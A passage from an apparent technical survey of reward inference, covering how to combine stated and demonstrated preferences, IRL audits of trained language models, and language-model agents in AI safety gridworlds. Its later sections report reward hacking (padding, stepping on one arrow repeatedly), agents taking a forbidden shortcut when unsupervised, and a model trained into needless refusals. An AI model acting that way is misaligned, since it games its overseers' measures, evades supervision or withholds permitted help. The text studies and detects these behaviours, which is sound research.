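|---|---|---|---|
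| Toast | 0.99 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Cake | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.00027 |

Starting from even odds, the agent comes to assign a probability of more than 99.8 per cent to her wanting cake. If she eats cake out of weakness, this estimate is badly wrong, because the agent has treated nine choices with the same cause as nine independent pieces of evidence.

The answer also depends on how many snacks the agent has seen and how often it assumes she eats what she wants, though these have little to do with which model is wrong. After three cakes and no toast, the agent would put the probability that she wants cake at 39 per cent, and a fourth cake would raise it to 72 per cent. If it assumed that she eats what she wants 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, the original ten snacks would leave it 79 per cent sure that she wants toast.

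With more than two possibilities, the product can favour something that neither source supports. Suppose Alice might also want pasta, and her statement has a probability of 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.05 if she wants pasta and 0.001 if she wants cake. Her snacks have probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.9 in the same order. The products are 0.0009 for toast, 0.0025 for pasta and 0.0009 for cake, so the agent concludes that she probably wants pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that when the sources conflict, every candidate reward has a very low likelihood under one of them, and rescaling such small numbers is likely to produce a meaningless result. They would rather have the agent fall back on a broader range of rewards.

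### Four requirements

How broad that range should be depends on what the agent does with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a household robot that can learn more about its owner's wishes later but has to be useful now. It should be able to bake a cake without knowing how she wants her walls painted, but it should avoid using up the last of the flour while it is unsure what she wants to eat. They set out four requirements for a combined belief.

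The belief about the true reward should allow for each source being right about different features. If a few weights in each reward are wrong, and the errors are independent, the true reward may match one source in its weight on cake and the other in its weight on toast, so every such mixture should keep some probability.

The belief about the reward should also include compromises between the sources. Alice asks an assistant to book the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. Her request suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which makes an hour of her time worth $9. Her past choices suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, or about 11 cents an hour. Which of the four available flights is best depends on what an hour is worth to her.

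| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | More than $3 |

Her request suggests she wants the last flight and her history suggests the first, but she could easily prefer one of the two in between. An assistant that considers only the two extremes would never ask her about those.

When both sources lead to the same behaviour, the belief should lead to it too. If a robot would use soap on the dishes under both rewards, it needn't ask whether to use soap. The strong form of this requirement applies to each feature separately, so the robot can be sure about the soap even if the sources disagree about everything else.

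Finally, the belief should give the two behaviours roughly equal weight. Otherwise, a source can prevail merely because its numbers are larger.

These requirements conflict because the more the agent trusts what the demonstration and the stated reward agree on, the worse it does when both are wrong about it.

### Mixing behaviours instead of weights

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, takes two reward functions as input. One might come from a designer and the other from an IRL algorithm that has watched her. MIRD generates each sample of its combined belief as follows:

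1. Draw a number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in the training environment, using the first reward for a fraction *b* of them, on average, and the second reward for the rest.
3. Run maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole set, as if one person with one reward had produced it, and keep the reward it finds.

Repeating this many times gives a distribution over rewards. MIRD takes its name and motivation from IRD but does not compute the IRD likelihood. Like the MaxEnt-Z approximation, it learns from the behaviour that a stated reward produces.

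Suppose the garden's owner writes a grass penalty of 2 but walks as if it were 0. With β at 1, simulated walkers take the long route 88 per cent of the time when the penalty is 2 and 12 per cent when it is 0. An even mixture of the two takes it half the time. If the step penalty stays at 1, the grass penalty that explains this is 1. Other values of *b* give penalties between 0 and 2.

IRL matches the average feature counts of the trajectories it learns from, so every reward that MIRD finds leads to average feature counts between those of the two inputs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any of these rewards therefore does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would with the worse of the two inputs. This holds if the agent plans with the degree of randomness that the IRL model assumes. The guarantee is modest, since following one input picked at random has the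 same worst case.

MIRD also meets the strong form of the agreement requirement, which averaging the weights does not. In one constructed example, an agent can move to one of three states. Each input reward favours a different state, and both of those states have a third feature that has no weight in either reward. Under the average of the two rewards, the agent moves to the remaining state, which lacks that feature. If the feature were soap use, the agent would use soap under either input reward but not under their average.

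But MIRD does not reliably include compromises when the sources disagree about more than one weight, and the results can be odd. In the flight example, simulated travellers nearly always take the $1 flight or the $9 flight, and an even mixture of the two averages $5 and 5 hours. Price and hours add up to 10 for both of those flights but only to 7 and 8 for the middle two. To reproduce the average, a single reward has to score the middle flights lower, so its weights on price and hours are both positive, as if Alice enjoyed paying more and flying longer. With these four flights she still gets one of the two that her words or her history suggested, but the agent would book a 9-hour flight for $9 if the airline added one.

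A variant called MIRD-IF, for independent features, builds every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other, and mixes trajectories simulated from all of them. For the flights, this adds two rewards that weigh a dollar and an hour equally, and the $2 flight scores highest under both. MIRD-IF satisfies the requirements about mixed weights and compromises, but the number of rewards to simulate doubles with every weight on which the inputs differ. It also guarantees agreement only when all of these combined rewards lead to the same behaviour.

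### Flour, dough, cake and toast

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested both versions in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and dough into cake or toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. They gave the robot a planner adapted from attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects. In each state *s* it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

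$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

Here *Q* is the value of an action, ∅ means doing nothing, and the average is over the rewards *r* in the combined belief. The second term penalizes an action by how much it would reduce the robot's ability to satisfy rewards that may turn out to be right, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty applies to single actions, not to whole plans, so the robot can start on a recipe and stop just before a step that would rule out an option.

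They compared MIRD with five simpler ways of combining the weights:

- adding the two rewards
- treating both as noisy measurements of the true reward, with Gaussian errors
- taking random weighted averages of the two
- picking at random among the rewards that MIRD-IF builds
- taking random weighted averages of those rewards

In one test, one input gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta. Adding the inputs produced a single reward with no uncertainty, so the robot made cake or toast. With MIRD and with weighted averages of the two inputs, the robot made dough and stopped, because the highest-scoring food under each input is made from dough. With MIRD-IF and the other three methods, it left the flour alone, because these methods gave some probability to a reward with no points for cake or toast, under which pasta is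 best.

Whether dough or flour is the better outcome depends on how wrong the two sources might be. If Alice certainly wants cake or toast, a robot that won't make dough is too cautious to be useful. If each source assigns too much reward to the option it ranks highest, she wants pasta, and a robot that has made dough can no longer provide it. The experiment can't determine which outcome is better, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues count each as meeting one requirement and failing another.

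In another test, both sources gave cake a positive reward. One of them was an algorithm that infers what people want from the state in which they left a room, and it inferred a small positive reward because the kitchen already contained a cake. Every method except the Gaussian one led the robot to bake another. The Gaussian method's belief about the reward for cake had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. That left a 22 per cent chance that Alice dislikes cake, which was enough to stop the robot from baking.

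The last test kept the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake between 0.01 and 0.7. Ideally the robot should make dough and wait, however small the reward for cake is. Adding the rewards always led to toast. Both versions of MIRD were much less likely to lead to toast than any method that combined weights, because they depend on how often each behaviour occurs, not on the size of the rewards behind it. But they sometimes led the robot to do nothing. If every simulated trajectory in a set makes toast, IRL may infer a negative reward for cake and dough, which makes the robot less likely to make dough.

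The kitchen is tiny, and each result comes from five runs. The researchers did not test the beliefs with an agent that asks questions, although this was one of the two uses they intended. MIRD also needs a full IRL run for each reward it samples, which the researchers expect to require too much computation in realistic environments.

### When both models are right

The agent doesn't need this caution if it has correct models of how the person speaks and acts. In that case, Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods, as one would for proxies written for separate gardens, with a separate β for each kind of feedback. If the garden's owner walks the long route once and also writes a grass penalty of 2, the agent learns as much as it would from two long walks. If she had written 2 but walked the short route, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out.

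The agent can use the same model to choose which kind of feedback to request next. Jeon and colleagues let an agent in simulated grid worlds request either a demonstration or a comparison of two trajectories from the person. Demonstrations were more useful at first and comparisons later. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as all its alternatives, so it rules out many rewards at once, but further demonstrations soon add little. Larian and colleagues found the same pattern with five requests. They also prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the least ambiguity, because they can rank the inferior routes, while demonstrations show only which route is best from a given start.

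Both results assume that people make no mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that if the person errs a lot, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations from the start, even when β is the same for both. A likely reason is that the agent can choose two very different trajectories, so even a careless person usually picks the better one.

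They also found that assuming too high a β does much more harm than assuming one that is too low. In the product rule, β determines how much weight each source gets, so when sources conflict, the agent tends to follow the one whose reliability it overestimates. To correct this, they give people a known reward, measure how well people follow it with each kind of feedback, and estimate β from the results. This improved inference even for people with systematic biases. It might not help with Alice, though. If the agent tests her by having her choose snacks for a friend whose tastes it knows, she may choose perfectly and still be unable to resist cake herself.

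If an agent learns from more than two sources and models one of them wrongly, the others can sometimes compensate. Baur and colleagues combined simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, then gave the agent a wrong model of one of them. On two grid worlds, the agent kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when it had the wrong model of comparisons, ratings or stops. It kept only 38 to 50 per cent when it overestimated the demonstrator's reliability, even though it had just one demonstration and correctly modelled 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

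### Finding out which source is wrong

A demonstration and a stated reward can disagree mildly even when both models are correct. In the garden, with correct models and β at 1, a walk and a proxy will point in opposite directions 21 per cent of the time. But in Alice's case, the agent's model gives her only a 1 per cent chance of saying "toast" if she wants cake, and her snacks are far less likely than that if she wants toast. It is much more plausible that one of the models is wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods loses this evidence, because the final rescaling doesn't preserve how small all the products were.

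The agent cannot tell from the disagreement alone which model is wrong. "She wants cake and was impressing her friends" and "she wants toast and gives in to cake" both predict exactly what it observed, so its belief about which is true does not change. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that many combinations of wishes and biases explain the same behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by also learning from tasks where the reward is known.

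The disagreement at least shows which features are in doubt, so the agent can ask about those. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to demonstrations alone. The robot uses the variation in a person's demonstrations to identify features she attended to poorly. It discards what it learned about those features, keeps what it learned about the other relevant ones, and asks her to compare trajectories that differ in the discarded features. It also tells her which features to concentrate on. In simulation, discarding the unreliable beliefs improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over standard questioning when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the revised beliefs and the explanations both helped, and each made the other more effective.

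A robot that looked for variation in Alice's snacks might not notice anything wrong, since she chooses cake so consistently. Asking her to compare cake with toast may get the same answer as before, for the same reason. A better question is one whose answer depends on which explanation is right. If she was trying to impress her friends, she may ask for cake when they are out of the room, but if she is struggling with temptation, she may ask the robot to stop buying it.

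## Recovering objectives from trained language models

People have preferences of their own, even if these are hard to infer from what they do, whereas a trained language model's behaviour comes from a reward that somebody else chose. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can treat the model's answers as demonstrations and look for a reward that would explain them. Most work that combines IRL with language models uses it to train them, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the field. Some researchers have instead applied IRL to finished models to find out what their training rewarded.

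### From a developer's wish to a reconstructed reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to these comparisons so that it can score any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Each step can introduce differences between what the developers want and what the language model learns to do.

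| Step | What it produces | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers decide what they want | Instructions for the people who compare answers | They leave something out |
| People compare answers | A set of preferences | They favour answers that are long or agree with them |
| An algorithm fits a reward model | A score for any answer | It rewards something that only goes along with good answers |
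| Training maximises the score | A trained model | The model finds an exploit, or hardly changes |
| IRL analyses the outputs | A reconstructed reward | Other rewards explain the outputs equally well |

Suppose a developer wants correct answers, but the people comparing answers can't check every fact and tend to pick the longer one. The reward model then gives extra points for length, and the trained model pads its answers. If IRL works perfectly, it finds the reward for length. It would find the same reward if the developer had wanted long answers, because her wishes affected the model only through the comparisons and the reward model. The outputs therefore can't reveal more about her wishes than the reward model does, and if training went badly, they may not reveal the reward model either.

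In one respect, a language model is an easier subject for IRL than a person. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model, *R* the reward and *k* the weight of the penalty. Training that reaches its optimum gives an answer τ to a prompt *x* the probability

$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/k}}{Z(x)}$$

This is Boltzmann choice with 1/*k* in place of β, except that answers the starting model favoured get extra weight. The formula is a guess about psychology when applied to a person, but here it follows from the training objective, if training came close to its optimum.

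The formula also shows why an auditor needs outputs from the starting model. Suppose *k* is 1 and the trained model gives a long answer 88 per cent of the time and a short one 12 per cent of the time. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the long answer's reward is about 2 higher than the short one's, but if it already gave the long answer 88 per cent of the time, the two rewards are equal.

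### Reconstructing a toxicity score

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity scorer, so the researchers knew what IRL should recover. They used non-toxic outputs of the trained models as demonstrations and toxic outputs of the original models as inferior alternatives. A maximum margin method then learned a reward that scored the demonstrations higher. Sorting the outputs by toxicity beforehand supplies much of the information that IRL is meant to recover.

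They checked the reconstructed rewards against the scorer and against 500 online comments, half of them labelled toxic. The paper reports accuracies of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one, but its error analysis implies about 75 and 85 per cent on the test comments. The smaller model's reconstruction correctly classified almost all the harmless comments but only half of the toxic ones.

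A reconstructed reward can match the labels without closely matching the original reward. The larger model's reconstruction agreed with the scorer on only 72 per cent of the comments. The published figures imply that the scorer matched the labels about 83 per cent of the time. Two classifiers that are right 85 and 83 per cent of the time would agree on about 73 per cent of comments if their mistakes were unrelated. The reconstruction therefore seems to have learned what toxic comments have in common without learning the scorer's mistakes. An auditor would most want to find those mistakes, because they are where the reward departs from what the developers wanted.

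In another run, training had hardly changed the smaller model, and the reconstruction classified every comment as harmless. It still agreed with the scorer on 64 per cent of the comments, because the scorer also classified most of them as harmless, so 72 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. This run also shows that what a model learns can differ from what training rewarded, since the scorer could recognise much of the toxic text but had little visible influence on the model's outputs.

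Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent with the reconstructed reward and to 22.2 per cent with the true one. Training on the true reward reduced the larger model's toxicity so little that matching this result is weak evidence of a good reconstruction.

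The reward was also only partially identifiable. The algorithm produced a reward after each of 60 rounds, and eight of these separated toxic from harmless text about equally well. Some worked mainly by punishing toxic text and others mainly by rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits her task. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

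### Learning from misclassified pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow the candidates by concentrating on the examples that the current reconstruction gets wrong. They collected 20,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a base model and one from the same model after training against toxicity. They treated the trained model's answer as the preferred one. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and θ is the list of reward weights, each pair gives a constraint:

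$$\theta \cdot (h^+ - h^-) \ge M$$

Standard maximum margin IRL requires the same margin *M* for every pair. Failure-aware IRL requires a larger margin for pairs that the current reward misranks or scores almost equally. A separate component of the reward learns the corrections, so that the difficult pairs don't disrupt what the rest has learned. The algorithm starts with the clearest errors and moves on to subtler ones. A maximum entropy version gives the difficult pairs more influence on the likelihood.

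Suppose a reward subtracts *a* points for each swear word and *b* for each insult, and the margin is 1. In one pair, the trained model's answer has one fewer swear word, so *a* must be at least 1. In another, its answer has one fewer insult but one more swear word, so *b* − *a* must be at least 1. The weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5 satisfy both constraints. If the algorithm counts the second pair as a failure and requires a margin of 2 there, it rules these weights out because *b* − *a* is only 1.5.

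Patel and colleagues prove that stricter margins always leave a smaller set of weights, but this doesn't rule out any ranking of texts unless something limits the size of the weights. Any reward that meets the original margins will meet the stricter ones if multiplied by a large enough number, and multiplying it doesn't change how it ranks texts. For example, doubling the weights to 2 and 5 satisfies the stricter margin and leaves the ranking the same. The training procedure penalises large weights in the correcting component, so the method may favour some rankings in practice, but only experiments can show whether it favours the right ones.

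The ground truth in these experiments was the toxicity classifier that supplied the training reward. For a model with 410 million parameters, the table shows how far each reconstruction was from the classifier, ignoring differences of scale and starting point. It also gives the AUC, the probability that a reward scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one.

| Maximum entropy method | AUC (higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
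|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best at telling the texts apart but the furthest from the true reward. (The paper's text describes it as the closest, but its table shows otherwise.) A likely reason is that the trained model's answer isn't always the less toxic of the two. If both answers are harmless, a reward that scores them equally is correct, and training it to score them far apart makes it worse. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat a real tie as an error.

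The reconstructed rewards were still useful for training. A new model trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward. On 10,000 comments labelled by people, the failure-aware reward was right where the standard one was wrong in 1,001 cases, and the reverse happened in 457. These results support using the method to reduce toxicity. The method was better than standard IRL at finding out what training rewarded only when it also had the labels.

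### Splitting a reward into clean and exploiting parts

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a reconstructed reward to detect and correct reward hacking. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B. Their algorithm, contrastive IRL, trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer to a prompt from a set that also contains four answers from the starting model.

By the formula for the trained model, an answer's probability after training, divided by its probability before, is exp(*R*/*k*)/*Z*(*x*). All five answers are to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for each and cancels. With *k* absorbed into *R*, the probability that answer *i* came from the trained model is

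$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{R(x,\tau_j)}}$$

The sum has only five terms, so the algorithm avoids summing over every possible answer. IRD's denominator is so hard to compute because it requires that kind of sum. But because of the cancellation, adding the same amount to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt changes nothing, so the reconstruction can compare two answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts.

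Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five known reward models, each of which they had used to train a language model. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89 throughout. The two rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way 84 to 88 per cent of the time. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards also behaved much like the originals. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. These results are much better evidence than the toxicity studies that IRL can recover what training rewarded, at least with 50,000 pairs of answers and access to the starting model.

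To split the reward, they use the fact that the last layer of the reward network is a weighted sum. Any way of dividing up the numbers that enter this layer therefore also divides up the reward. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few features from a large dictionary, makes the division:

$$\hat R = \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin S} \omega_i f_i}_{\text{clean}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} \omega_i f_i + C}_{\text{exploiting}}$$

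Here *f*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is, ωᵢ is how much reward the feature adds per unit of activity, *C* is a constant, and *S* is the set of features that exploit the reward.

Choosing *S* requires roughly 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacked, meaning that they score well but are bad. A feature belongs to *S* if it adds reward on these answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its average on answers in general. For example, a feature for helpfulness might add 1.2 points on hacked answers and 1.0 on answers in general, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, so the feature stays in the clean part. A feature for repeating the question might add 0.5 points on hacked answers and 0.1 on answers in general, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference is four standard deviations, so this feature goes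 into the exploiting part.

For a model that had learned to write too much, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. For a model that had learned to be too cautious, it flagged 19, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The size of the exploiting part distinguished hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward score.

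Beigi and colleagues then tested four ways of retraining the models. Three changed the reward: they rewarded only the clean part, subtracted the exploiting part as a penalty, or capped the exploiting part at a fixed level. The fourth, which took the least compute, sampled 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest clean score after subtracting the penalty. The first two columns of results come from an experiment in which a "gold" reward stands in for real quality, and the last two come from the over-cautious model.

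| Correction | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Reward the clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Subtract the exploiting part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap the exploiting part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
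| Fine-tune on the best of 16 answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

InfoRM did best on these measures among the five existing methods tested, but all four corrections beat it on the gold reward and on needless refusals. The over-cautious model became more willing to answer harmless questions but not harmful ones.

However, the information about which behavior is unwanted came from the hacked examples. IRL can show that restating the question earns reward, but not that the developers would object. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like, which limits the method when a model finds an exploit nobody expected.

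### From the reward to the intention

An auditor without such examples would need a method like IRD. She would treat the reconstructed reward as a proxy and infer what the developer probably wanted, given the tests in which that reward seemed to work.

Suppose IRL finds a bonus for length in a language model's reward, and the developer could have used a reward model with the bonus or one without it. If all her test questions needed long answers, her choice is not evidence about length, just as the garden owner's zero was not evidence about lava. If she also tested a question that needed only a one-word answer, saw the padded reply and kept the bonus, her choice is evidence that she likes length for its own sake.

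The model's outputs are identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out from other sources what the developer tested and which alternatives she had. The developer may also never have chosen between two reward models. She may have chosen the instructions, after which other people chose between answers and an algorithm fitted the scores. A full inference would need an observation model for each of those human choices. Developers have an easier starting point, since they can examine their own reward model instead of reconstructing it.

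A search for papers from 2025 onwards found no test of IRD itself on a large language model. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying the objectives of language models and cites the idea of IRD.

### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Researchers can more easily tell whether an agent follows its score or the purpose behind it when they have written down both. In 2017, Leike and colleagues introduced the AI safety gridworlds, small grids built for this. In several of them, the agent can learn from an observed reward that differs from a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

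Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these grids to four language models released in 2025. Each prompt contained the grid, identified the agent's symbol, and listed the four possible moves and the model's most recent moves and observations. The printed prompts mention no goal, reward or score, so the models had to infer the purpose from the map. The paper describes some of the results as specification gaming, but the models could not have been pursuing a score that was missing from their prompts. The table shows the results for two of the models.

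| Grid | What the designers want | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden reward | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed / hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Complete laps | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Absent supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is watching | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato watering | Water the plants instead of making them look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
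| Safe interruptibility | Don't avoid or disable the off switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

In the boat race, the observed reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the map that it should go round the track. Completing laps earned more of both rewards, so GPT-5-mini's strategy failed by either measure.

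In the absent supervisor environment, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. When the supervisor is absent, the observed reward leaves out the penalty for the shortcut, but the hidden reward includes it. An agent that never noticed the supervisor would therefore show the same gap between the two rewards as one that took advantage of the absence.

Good results could also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on safe interruptibility because it mistook the tile marked "I", which can interrupt the agent, for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after being switched off, concluded that it must have picked up the item.

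Çağatan and Zhao also told Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal of the boat race, which was to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version reached without being told. They conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem. The 31-point improvement suggests that it was a large part of the problem for this model, though they tested only one model on one grid.

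Training on the observed reward gave clearer evidence of score-seeking. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which had scored badly on both the observed and hidden rewards before training. In the boat race, the two largest learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned an observed reward of only 24 by completing laps, so going round the track would have raised the trained models' observed reward only slightly. With the absent supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, though the researchers ran out of computing budget before its training had settled.

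They tried to correct this on some of the grids by crediting individual moves more precisely, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their history and rewarding randomness in their choices. None of these changes led the models to the intended behaviour, because they never produced it often enough during training for it to be reinforced. If an auditor ran IRL on the trained boat-race agents, she could at best recover the reward for crossing arrows, since their behaviour contains no evidence that anyone wanted laps.
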